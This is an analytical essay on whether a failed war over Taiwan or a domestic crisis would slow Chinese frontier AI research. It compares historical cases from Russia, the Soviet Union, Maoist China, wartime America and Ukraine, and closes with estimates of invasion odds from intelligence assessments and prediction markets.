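Attention brought DeepSeek customers and restrictions. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to use its models. Officials in Zhejiang, its home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. These measures may keep talent and ideas in China, but they make it harder for researchers to learn from colleagues abroad.

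The leadership's new interest in AI did little to reassure private investors. In the first quarter of 2025, just after R1 appeared, venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50% lower than a year earlier. By contrast, when the government published its first national AI plan in 2017, China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% to 48%. The economy was then growing by more than 6% a year, and foreign investors were still keen on China. Official attention seems to attract private money mainly when investors are already confident, and they wouldn't be confident after a lost war.

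Other companies may not be able to do the same. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered within two years, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and few of them had a profitable hedge fund behind them. DeepSeek itself probably needs the leadership more now than it did in 2023. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. The number of Huawei chips his company can get instead depends on Chinese factories that rely on state support.

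### Would the current plans survive a distraction?

Since 2025 Beijing has written much of its support for AI into formal plans. At the April 2025 study session Xi called for concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software. In August the State Council (2025) published detailed instructions for the AI+ Initiative, which told every ministry and region to carry it out under the NDRC's coordination. Two weeks after the State Council drew them up, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration completed a plan for the energy sector, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). A plan for manufacturing came later. The ministries needed the leadership to set the direction but could write the sector plans themselves.

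The AI+ targets would do little to protect frontier research. The goal is for more than 70% of the relevant users to adopt new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could reach both targets with models Chinese companies have already published, even if nobody trained a better one. The AI+ document also promises more public funding but gives no sums.

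China's legislature approved the country's current five-year plan in March 2026. It covers 2026 to 2030 and sets more ambitious goals for frontier AI. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes a commitment to explore "pathways towards general AI" and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. The plan also calls for "unconventional measures" on computer chips and a few other technologies.

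The plan's 20 main indicators are less encouraging for AI researchers, because none of them measures AI. Eight are binding, meaning the government assigns responsibility for meeting them, and these cover schooling, pollution, forests, grain, energy and carbon emissions. The closest to AI is a non-binding target for total research spending to grow by more than 7% a year. Research spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, so growth could slow considerably and China would still meet the target. The target also covers every field, so spending on missiles could replace spending on language models without affecting the total.

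In an emergency, officials would therefore have firmer orders to protect the grain supply than to protect AI laboratories. The plan gives its major projects priority in central government spending, which should benefit some chip and computing projects. But it sets no minimum for AI, and the State Council can propose changes to it if a review finds them necessary.

Much of the money also comes from outside the central budget. In March 2025 the NDRC announced a fund to invest in new technologies, worth 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) according to The Wire China. The government expected local governments and private investors to supply much of it over time. RAND sees a similar shift across Chinese industrial policy, from direct spending towards investment funds, targeted loans and purchasing rules that spread the cost. These arrangements can run for years without the leadership's attention, but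 in a deep recession local governments, banks and companies would have much less to contribute.

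## Have costly wars and internal crises slowed research in the past?

Writers on China often compare a future war over Taiwan with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but they usually focus on leaders and armies rather than research. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* warns that Xi, like Vladimir Putin, might start a war based on over-optimistic reports. It mentions China's 1979 war with Vietnam because the Chinese army hasn't fought a major conflict since. People who want governments to run crash research programmes look to the Second World War instead, usually citing the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

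Two works come closer to addressing research, but their claims seem to conflict. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames the war, sanctions and emigration for widening Russia's technological gap with other countries. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds and probably speed up military AI. They reason from case studies and don't measure research output. Existing measurements suggest that both claims can be true of the same country at the same time.

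### Russia since 2022

The earliest good figures on who left Russia come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) rechecked the profiles of 15,543 very active developers who had listed a Russian location in February 2021, once in June 2022 and again in November. By November, after Russia had begun calling up reservists, 11.1% listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of developers in ten other countries of the region. Another 13.2% of the Russian developers had removed their location or entered an unusable one, compared with 2.4% in the other ten countries. Some had probably moved abroad, while others may just have become cautious.

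If only developers who listed a new address are counted as having left, Russia's losses exceeded its neighbours' by about 8 percentage points. If everyone who hid their location or deleted their account had also left, the difference would be 20 points. The developers who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed, so a headcount understates the damage. Few emigrants seem to have come back. The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* cautiously estimates that 650,000 Russians in total had left since 2022 and stayed away, and cites research that no more than 8% have returned since the summer of 2023.

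Academics left more slowly than developers. Lovakov, a researcher at Russia's HSE University, used the publications database Scopus to track changes in the country where each researcher most often worked. After subtracting arrivals, Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. That is about 2.4% over three years, well below the share of developers it lost in nine months. Computer science was among the fields that lost most. Programmers can move to Georgia or Armenia and keep working on a laptop, without the laboratory a physicist would need.

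*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) reports much larger numbers from another database, OpenAlex. More than 5,500 scholars who had left Russia published abroad in 2023, and the number still publishing in Russia fell by over 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. The drop does not measure emigration alone, because it covers only people who had published in Russia before 2014. No newcomers could join that group, and retirements would have shrunk it even without a war. Some of the drop may also reflect recent papers that OpenAlex had not yet added.

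The figure of 5,500 has a different problem. Ding counts scholars as departed only if they have no Russian address on any publication from 2014 onwards. Someone who published in Moscow in 2020 and in Munich in 2023 would not count, even though the war might have driven such a person out. Ding also estimates both a sudden jump in departures in 2022 and a faster rise afterwards, but the data end in 2023, and a model with two free parameters will always fit two years perfectly. Lovakov's estimate seems safer.

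Chips became scarce in Russia at once. The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, Taiwan and South Korea followed, and TSMC stopped deliveries. *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, estimates from United Nations trade data that Russia's imports of AI chips and related parts in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those 2024 imports, up from 22% in 2021.

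China and Hong Kong's share rose because Russia's imports from other suppliers fell much further, not because China replaced the lost chips. For every 100 units Russia imported before the war, it imported 16 afterwards, while the number from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, from 22 to about 15. The trade data don't include smuggled goods, but a former Russian technology executive told the Journal that the main difficulty was buying chips "at scale", and intermediaries who can find a few hundred processors may not be able to find 50,000.

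By 2025 the effect on Russian AI models was plain. The best Russian model ranked 25th on a leaderboard where users compare answers in Russian. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta tested models from the Russian companies T-Bank and MTS and found that they were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, according to IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*. The developers of GigaChat, the flagship model of the state-owned bank Sber, admitted that DeepSeek's V3 had inspired them.

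The main reason to be careful with this case, however, is that Russia was never close to the frontier, so it can't show how far a country near the top would fall. Russian researchers published fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, while Chinese researchers published over 1,500 and American ones over 2,000, according to Stanford University figures cited in Fortune (2022). Kiselev adds that Russian research spending had barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010, and puts much of the blame on weak property rights and courts, so some of the gap would have opened without the war.

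Over the same years, Russian engineers made progress with AI for weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian engineers who examined the drone, called the V2U, found a computer able to run image-recognition software but no radio link for a person to steer it. Volunteers and civilian engineers built many of Russia's new drones in garages, and the state then paid to mass-produce the ones that worked.

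The parts in these drones help explain why frontier research suffered while weapons research grew. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in captured Russian drones, more than half of them from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are cheap, small and easy to resell through third countries. A drone needs one modest processor, whereas a frontier model needs tens of thousands of the best chips in one place and people who can make them work together, which is much harder to arrange under sanctions.

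### The Soviet break-up

The Soviet Union's science system was about as large as America's, and it shrank within a few years of the state's collapse in 1991. Russia had 992,000 researchers in 1990, according to an official of the Russian Academy of Sciences whom The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012* quotes. By 1995 it had 518,700, a fall of 48%, according to HSE data in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Faces Talent Drain as War and Repression Drive Scientists Abroad*. (The outlet is Ukrainian and hardly neutral, but the numbers come from a Russian university.)

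Money disappeared first, leaving many scientists unpaid for months and laboratories short of supplies and sometimes of running water. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists who took posts abroad and thousands of others who gave up science. According to Russian government estimates, the Academy of Sciences, home to the most prestigious basic research, lost 6.5% of its researchers between 1991 and 1993, while industrial research lost 31% and universities 35%. The industrial figure is more worrying for China because companies do most of its frontier AI research.

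*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) tests how much the money mattered by studying emergency grants funded by the financier George Soros in 1993. Over 28,000 scientists received $500 each, about a year's salary. Applicants needed at least three publications in recognised journals since 1988. A scientist with three papers is probably much like one with two, so Ganguli compared people just above the threshold with people just below it. The grant more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold, made them more likely to stay in science, and had lasting effects.

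The individual grants cost only about $14 million in total. In an earlier version of the study, Ganguli (2011) found that the grants mainly kept scientists outside Moscow from leaving the profession and those in Moscow from leaving the country. A separate payment of $1,000 to the research teams of top scientists raised output but seems to have made emigration easier, perhaps because scientists who kept publishing stayed attractive to foreign employers.

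This suggests that a government in serious trouble could keep many researchers for very little money. It is less encouraging for frontier AI, which also needs data centres that emergency salaries wouldn't cover. The study also concerns scientists near the threshold, so it can't show what would have kept the top scientists.

The main confounder is that much else changed at the same time. Soviet citizens could suddenly travel and take private jobs, and the old system had employed many people on military projects that were no longer needed. Some of the decline may therefore have been a sensible shrinking of an oversized sector. But the number of researchers kept falling after the economy recovered, from 426,000 in 2000 to 368,900 in 2010, despite a long oil boom.

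### China's own record

The Cultural Revolution did more damage to Chinese science than any other internal crisis. Mao Zedong launched it in 1966, and it ended with his death ten years later. Universities admitted about 164,000 new students in 1965 and almost none over the next four years. The national entrance exam did not return until December 1977, when 5.7 million people competed for about 270,000 places. Red Guards attacked professors, officials sent researchers to work on farms, and most scientific journals stopped publishing.

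So few journals were published during the Cultural Revolution that nobody can measure the loss of research well, and student numbers are the best substitute. Ordinary laboratories stopped within months, but the shortage of trained scientists lasted for decades, because the missing class of 1968 would have been senior researchers in the 1990s. The Cultural Revolution did not cause all of the damage, since China was already poor and isolated before 1966. Soviet advisers had left in 1960, and a famine had killed tens of millions.

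China continued the work its leaders considered vital for defence. It tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched its first satellite in April 1970. A secret military programme to treat malaria, begun in 1967 to help North Vietnam's soldiers, led to the discovery of artemisinin, still one of the most important malaria drugs. But even defence scientists were not always protected. In 1968 a mob in Beijing beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of the country's leading missile scientists, and Premier Zhou Enlai only then ordered a list of specialists whom the authorities had to protect.

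The war with Vietnam had no comparable effect on research. Chinese troops invaded in February 1979 to punish Vietnam for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's China-backed government, and withdrew after about a month. Estimates of Chinese deaths range from around 7,000 to more than 25,000. The invasion failed in its main purpose, since Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another decade. It might count as a strategic blunder, though some historians think China's leaders mostly wanted to show that the Soviet Union wouldn't defend Vietnam, its ally.

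China's official defence spending rose from 16.8 billion yuan in 1978 to 22.3 billion in 1979, then fell back to 16.8 billion by 1981. The economy grew by more than 7% in both 1979 and 1980. There seems to be no study of how the 1979 war with Vietnam affected research, but Chinese science was recovering in these years, as universities filled up again and students went abroad.

Economic reform began two months before China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it could easily have hidden any damage the war did to research. Foreign governments also reacted mildly. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, had signed a science agreement with President Jimmy Carter in Washington less than three weeks before the attack, and the cooperation went ahead. A failed invasion of Taiwan would almost certainly end such cooperation. The case is a reminder that a costly, unsuccessful war needn't slow research, but it is a much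 better guide to the effects of a short border war than to those of a war over Taiwan.

### Research that war sped up

The American research effort of 1940 to 1945 is the standard example of war helping science. Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who cite the Manhattan Project often overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that started it. The agency ran dozens of other programmes and signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly half a billion dollars in total. Its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 in 1945. The agency also supported the mass production of penicillin.

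Most results came within one to four years, partly because researchers could build on earlier discoveries such as British radar technology and penicillin. But Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the agency, estimated in 1945 that the war had left the United States with about 150,000 fewer science and technology graduates, because young people had gone to fight or work instead of studying.

Gross and Sampat warn against generalising too far from this case. The American economy grew by more than half during the war, no enemy bombed its laboratories, and the country gained scientists who had fled Europe. The United States also entered the war because Japan attacked it, not through a blunder of its own, and Japan lost. American success therefore shows what a rich country can do when it redirects its science, but not what happens to a country whose own mistake has made it poorer.

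Ukraine has had far less favourable conditions since 2022. Its research spending fell by 38.5%, and about 12% of its scholars lost their homes or workplaces, according to work that Ding cites. Physics World reports that a survey of Ukrainian scientists that ended in December 2022 suggested that up to 7% would never return to research in the country. A fifth of those who stayed could no longer use their institute's old site.

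Paper counts can miss this kind of damage. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) found that Ukrainian publications in the social sciences and humanities kept rising during the first two years of the war, but work on many of those papers must have begun before the invasion. None of the 21 most productive authors the study followed stopped listing a Ukrainian institution, though any who had moved abroad might well have kept their old affiliation. Emigration measures based on listed affiliations would miss such people, in Russia as well as in Ukraine.

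Drone development in Ukraine grew rapidly while general science shrank. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, counted 41 new aircraft companies in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, nearly all of them drone makers. The industry lost money in 2022 and made a profit in 2023. It produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine aimed to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

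*The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), by the Kyiv research group KSE Institute, values Ukraine's 2025 drone output at $6.3 billion. It puts growth over 2024 at 137% in some places and 127% in another. Output of ground robots rose almost sixfold from a low base. The estimates leave out drones built by army brigades, so true production is probably higher.

These figures measure manufacturing, which can grow much faster than research. Progress in autonomy has been slower. Ukrainian engineers have built software that steers a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target after jamming cuts its radio link. In late 2025 OSW still judged that the technology needed more work, because poor video made targets hard to identify and the software couldn't reliably hit a weak spot on a tank. Russian forces had meanwhile gained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, an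 older idea that Ukraine had tried and dropped.

Ukraine also relied on outside help. Foreign governments supported its budget, and Chinese factories made 98% of the lightest drones it imported in 2024. Many goods reached Ukraine through other countries, especially Poland. Its drone industry would have grown much more slowly without these imports, so they are the main confounder here.

### The cases compared

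| Case | Shock and channel | Best measured outcome | Time lag | Main confounder | Likeness to China today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia since 2022 | War and sanctions; loss of staff and chips | 8 points more developers gone than in nearby countries; AI chip imports down 84% | Months for staff and chips, about three years for models | AI was weak before the war | Moderate: private technology firms and imported chips, but an economy about an eighth the size and borders that stayed open |
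| Soviet break-up | State collapse; loss of pay and supplies | Researchers in Russia down 48% in five years | One to four years | Oversized science sector, new freedom to leave | Low: large science system, but hardly any private research |
| Cultural Revolution | Political campaign; persecution, closed universities | New students down from 164,000 a year to almost none | Months for laboratories, decades for staffing | Earlier isolation and famine | Low: same party, but a poor, closed economy without private research |
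| China's 1979 war | Failed punitive invasion; brief rise in military spending | No visible decline in research | None visible | Reform and opening | Low: poor economy, opening borders, supportive foreign partners |
| United States, 1940–45 | World war; state contracts for research | Radar laboratory up from a few dozen people to nearly 4,000 | One to four years | Growing economy, safe territory | Moderate: huge economy and strong private firms, but little need for imported technology |
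| Ukraine since 2022 | Invasion; money moved to weapons | Research spending down 38.5%; about 2.2 million drones made in 2024 | One to two years | Foreign money and parts | Low: tiny economy, though private firms depend on imports and most men can't leave |

China has a combination of features that no single past case has. It is an enormous economy whose private AI developers are near the frontier but still depend on foreign chips. Its government can close the borders but normally lets researchers travel.

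### What separates decline from growth

Countries lose research capacity quickly when researchers can leave and have somewhere to go. Russia kept its borders open even after it began calling up reservists, and its best-connected programmers were the most likely to leave. The loss can be lasting. Wachs cites research finding that local research in Germany suffered for decades after academics emigrated under the Nazis and others died in wartime bombing, while places that lost only buildings recovered sooner.

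A country can also lose people who are already abroad. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States let Chinese students stay, and more than 50,000 Chinese citizens became permanent residents under a 1992 law.

Keeping scientists in a country helps its research only if they can still work. Hardly any scientists could leave China during the Cultural Revolution, but research collapsed anyway because the state persecuted them.

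A government damages research differently when it moves money between fields than when it runs out of money. Soviet science lost its funding in nearly every field at once. Ukraine and the United States put money into weapons research while much ordinary research lost staff or funds. In Ukraine, drone makers boomed in the same year that historians and physicists were looking for somewhere to work, so a national total for research would hide most of what happened there.

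Leaders protected fields they thought would help them fight. Mao's government kept hydrogen bomb research going while it shut universities, and Russia has pushed military autonomy while its language models depend on Chinese ones. But a field's military usefulness doesn't supply the parts it lacks. Russian drone makers could use small commercial chips, while Russian developers of large models could not get enough powerful ones. Putin has called for Russia to lead in both kinds of AI, so access to foreign supplies seems to explain more of the difference between them than the government's priorities do.

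Whether the state survives matters most in the worst cases. The Soviet Union is the only state on the list that disappeared, and its research declined for the longest. But research also suffered under the governments behind the Cultural Revolution and the invasion of Ukraine, and both survived. A government that survives can still pay researchers, but it may stop them from working or fail to get them equipment.

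### What this implies for Chinese AI

China's military planners already treat AI as central to future war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes a shift from "informationized" warfare, which depends on networks and data, to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders decide what to do. The army also uses AI in war games to make up for its lack of combat experience. Its generals would therefore have reason to ask for more AI research after a failed war, especially if they blamed the defeat on poor information or slow decisions.

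Suppose China lost a war over Taiwan and the party stayed in power. If Beijing kept its researchers in the country and protected spending on AI, China would look more like wartime America than like Russia in 1992. But its access to foreign chips and partners would look like Russia's in 2022. Much as has happened in Russia, AI for drones, command systems and surveillance would most likely advance while general-purpose models fell further behind American ones.

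China's research would probably decline less than Russia's did. China has its own chip factories and strong models, and four years of export controls have forced its developers to prepare. Its economy is also more than eight times the size of Russia's, so isolating it would cost other countries more, and they might give up sooner.

When Russia lost its Western suppliers, however, it could turn to China for chips and for open models good enough to build on. China would have no comparable partner, because nobody outside the American-led group of countries makes better AI chips than China does, and the best models abroad are mostly American and closed. Chinese developers would have to replace what they lost by themselves.

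Military and general AI also overlap more than the Russian case suggests. A language model that can find flaws in software is useful for cyberattacks, and one that can plan and summarise is useful to a military staff. If Chinese generals decided that they needed the most capable general models, frontier research would get the protection that hydrogen bomb research had in 1967. If they mainly wanted drones, the same engineers would spend the war making small models run on cheap chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's account of Chinese doctrine is consistent with both possibilities.

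Among domestic crises, a state collapse would resemble Russia in the 1990s. A political purge that treated scientists as suspects, especially those with foreign contacts, would be closer to the Cultural Revolution. Such a purge could do great harm even if scientists could not emigrate and the government had ample money.

### Why six cases can't give a probability

Research declined in three of the six cases (Russia, the Soviet Union and the Cultural Revolution) and held up or grew in the other three. That 50% rate would be a very imprecise estimate of the chance that a crisis slows research, even if the six were a random sample of relevant crises. A standard calculation that starts by treating every probability as equally likely gives a 95% range of about 18% to 82%.

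The count also depends on how each case is classified. If drones matter more than language models, Russia belongs among the cases of growth, and the range becomes 10% to 71%. Ukraine moves from growth to slowdown if general science matters more than weapons.

The six cases are not a random sample. Historians write about crises that ruined or transformed science, and few people study the many wars and revolts that left laboratories much as they were. The 1979 war is in the table because it involved China, and there might be dozens of short, unsuccessful border wars elsewhere with similar results. The cases are also not independent, since Russia and Ukraine have been fighting the same war and both inherited their research systems from the Soviet Union. Only some of the crises began with a blunder by the country's own leaders, and none struck a country that was a few months behind the world's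 best in a technology as dependent on imported equipment as frontier AI.

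## How likely is such a blunder, and would it come in time to matter?

Past crises are too few and too different to yield a probability, so an estimate has to start from how Beijing makes decisions now and what intelligence agencies and forecasters expect. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Taiwan, so the chance of a secession crisis serious enough to slow AI research is much harder to estimate.

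### Why a leader might misjudge a war

A leader can start a losing war because his subordinates tell him that he will win it. Officers who report problems risk their careers, so some of them report success instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Xi Jinping thinks there is an even chance that his forces are ready to take Taiwan, and he asks his generals. If the forces are ready, the generals report that they are 90% of the time. If the forces aren't ready, fear makes the generals report that they are anyway 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, a report of readiness should raise Xi's estimate only to

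0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%.

But if Xi believes that his generals would hide a problem only 10% of the time, the same report raises his estimate to 90%. He would then go to war with far more confidence than the evidence justified. A leader who knew how much his officers flattered him would discount what they told him and might be cautious.

Some bad news does seem to get through. The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026) finds that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion of Taiwan would be extremely difficult and could well fail, especially if American forces intervened. A U.S. official suggested that Chinese military officials were dissatisfied with their own readiness, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Neither source shows what Xi himself hears or believes.

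Xi has removed many of the people who could warn him. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, used to have seven members. Investigations and expulsions have left only Xi and one other member active. He had the final word even when the commission was full, but with more generals on it, one was more likely to object.

In the short run, the purges probably make an attack less likely. American officials think the anti-corruption campaign kept the Chinese military from achieving as much as it had intended in 2025, and that year's exercises were smaller and less threatening than in previous years. The exercises recovered somewhat in 2026. Over a longer period, the purges could make a misjudgement more likely, because the new commanders will owe their posts to Xi and will have seen what happened to their predecessors. This is a guess, though, since corrupt officers have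 the most to hide and their replacements might report more honestly.

Even a well-informed leader might attack if he thought his chances were getting worse. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China's leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population reduce China's power relative to America's. Xi is also in his seventies and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. For example, if an invasion had a 40% chance of success now and 20% in 2035, it would probably fail either way, but a leader who thought unification essential might prefer to try now.

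Beijing's peaceful methods also seem to be failing. The share of Taiwan's outward investment going to China fell from 44% in 2016 to 11% in 2023 (Kowalewski 2026, *Washington’s China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment*). More people on the island now call themselves Taiwanese, and fewer call themselves Chinese or both. Xi may prefer to avoid war, but he could come to see force as the only method left.

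### Reasons to wait

Xi has a political reason to be cautious until at least the end of 2027. The Communist Party's next congress, due that autumn, will choose the country's leaders for the next five years. A failed war just before it would give Xi's rivals their best chance to replace him, but this reason for delay disappears once the congress is over.

Taiwan's presidential election in early 2028 gives Beijing another reason to wait. Some Chinese officials hope it will produce a friendlier government, according to The Straits Times. If the Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term in a row, and especially if President Lai Ching-te won again, Beijing might look more seriously at using force. One US official suggested that 2028 would then become tense. So two of Beijing's main reasons for patience could disappear within a few months of each other.

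President Trump has also said that Xi told him China would not attack Taiwan while Trump was in office. Beijing has never confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*. Such a promise would last only until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. American officials disagree about how much the 2028 US presidential election would affect China's plans, and one thinks Beijing sees little difference between the two parties on Taiwan.

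The economic costs of a war give Beijing a reason for caution in any year. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, thinks that these costs and the political consequences will keep Beijing from using force. He grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, when people there expected a war. Now a new airport is expanding three kilometres from the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen, and developers are building railways and industrial parks along the coast, mostly with government money. Liu finds it hard to reconcile such long-term investment with plans for an imminent attack.

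Fujian's building boom is fairly weak evidence against a conflict, and Liu accepts that it doesn't rule one out. The officials who approve an airport probably wouldn't know about a secret war plan. Local governments also have their own reasons to build, and the military could use some of the new runways and railways.

Liu's more important argument is that Beijing thinks time is on its side. It pays companies in Fujian to recruit young Taiwanese, keeps up military pressure, and seems willing to wait unless Taipei declares formal independence. Recent American policy may have encouraged this patience. Trump has held back approval of an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he calls a "negotiating chip". If Beijing expects American support for the island to weaken further, it has good reason to wait.

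Liu and Kowalewski disagree about whether time favours Beijing, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. Taiwan's economy and its people's sense of identity have moved away from China, but American support looks less certain than it did. The odds of war depend on which trend Xi considers more important, and outsiders can only guess.

### An attack might succeed

Attacking Taiwan would be a blunder in the usual sense only if it went badly, and it might not. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, has argued that China can't conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replies that being unsure whether China would win is different from being confident that it would lose. He thinks China may already have a credible path to success, though success would be far from certain if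 American forces fought back.

They disagree mainly about ships. Blair thinks the shortage of naval landing craft is the most important limit on an invasion. Shugart answers that the Chinese military has spent years preparing civilian vessels to fill the gap. Crews have practised launching amphibious armoured vehicles from modified ferries, so these ships could join the first assault as well as bring supplies later. China has also built floating bridges that let ships unload vehicles where there is no port.

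Shugart makes a good case that counting only navy ships understates what China could land. It is less clear whether the landing force could stay supplied while American submarines and missiles attacked its shipping. A US official told Reuters that "way too many pieces" were still missing for what would probably be the hardest military operation since the Normandy landings. Because informed people disagree this much, an even chance of failure is a reasonable starting assumption.

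A quick victory could still lead to a costly occupation, but it would make a sudden collapse of Chinese AI research much less likely. If the war failed, Chinese laboratories would suffer the same losses whether the failure was foreseeable or just unlucky.

### What the intelligence agencies expect

In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community judged that "Chinese leaders do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". It added that they had no fixed timeline for unification and preferred to achieve it without force. In their 2024 and 2025 reports, the agencies described China's growing ability to attack but took no position on whether it intended to, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat, says no Taiwan invasion planned by*.

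The year 2027 had become an unofficial deadline. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, warned that China wanted to be ready to invade within six years. Yang (2026), in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, describes how this became known as the "Davidson window" and made Taiwan's military reforms more urgent. In late 2025 the Pentagon still reported that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. That is consistent with the March assessment, because a government can prepare for a war it doesn't plan to start.

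The word "currently" in the assessment leaves room for China's leaders to change their minds, and the report mainly covers threats over the following year, so most of 2027 falls at or beyond the end of that period. Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that intentions "can change in a New York second" and that the spending matters more. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts thought the judgement about 2027 was faulty. A senior Taiwanese security official told CNN that China was adjusting its timeline, not giving up.

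Kowalewski raises the more serious problem that the public judgement covers only an invasion. China could also blockade Taiwan, fire missiles at it or sabotage its power and communications, all of which take less military skill than a landing. In April 2025 it practised a blockade and precision strikes in an exercise named "Strait Thunder-2025A". A blockade would be enough to stop Taiwan's chip exports, so a judgement about invasion alone leaves out part of the danger to AI research.

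By October 2026, two current US officials, one former official and another person familiar with US thinking had told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely. They did not extend that assessment to 2028 or later.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites publish odds, but their questions differ and the odds change as deadlines approach. In July 2025, Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave a 20% chance on the question *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, which excludes limited fighting that doesn't lead to a major war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold odds of about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay gives Xi's age as 72, so it seems to date from between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author thought the 22% a little high and had bet against it.

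More recently, in late July 2026, people betting real money on Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 13%, according to Orrery's market-tracking page *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

| Date | Source | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold | Attack intended as an invasion by the end of 2027 | 20% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Manifold, quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
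| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Manifold, quoted in the same essay | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
| March 2026 | U.S. Intelligence Community | Invasion in 2027 | Not currently planned |
| July 2026 | Polymarket, via Orrery | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% |
| October 2026 | US officials, via The Straits Times | Invasion before 2028 | Increasingly unlikely |

The fall from 20% to 13% may reflect the shorter time remaining rather than a belief among traders that Beijing had become less dangerous. About 29 months remained in July 2025 and 17 in late July 2026. At a constant monthly risk, a 20% chance over 29 months would fall to about 12% over 17 months. The two sites also attract different people, so small differences between their estimates mean little.

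Polymarket's odds of an invasion may also be somewhat too high. A bet against an invasion cost 87 cents in July and pays a dollar if there isn't one by the end of 2027. A trader who thought the true chance was 5% could expect 95 cents back, a return of roughly 6% a year. That isn't much for tying up money for 17 months, so sceptics have little reason to push the odds down. Trading was also light, at only $16,400 in a day.

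These prices give a rough estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2030. If the chance is 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, the chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029, given peace until then, is (37 − 22) / (100 − 22), or about 19%. Combining this with the newer 13% figure for the period through 2027 gives about 30% before 2030. This estimate mixes prices from two sites and two dates, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points.

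A conflict could also begin by accident, without anyone in Beijing deciding to invade. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which can be legal grounds for Japan to take military action. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects China to send more ships to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and warns that an accident there could escalate. None of the forecasts in the table covers such an accident.

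### The odds of a revolt or collapse

Another regional revolt is fairly likely but would barely affect AI research. The relevant probability is that of state collapse, which has never happened in the People's Republic.

Laplace's rule of succession is a rule of thumb for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, it puts the chance for the next year at 1 / (*n* + 2). The People's Republic has existed for 77 years, which gives about 1.3% for the next year and about 5% over four years.

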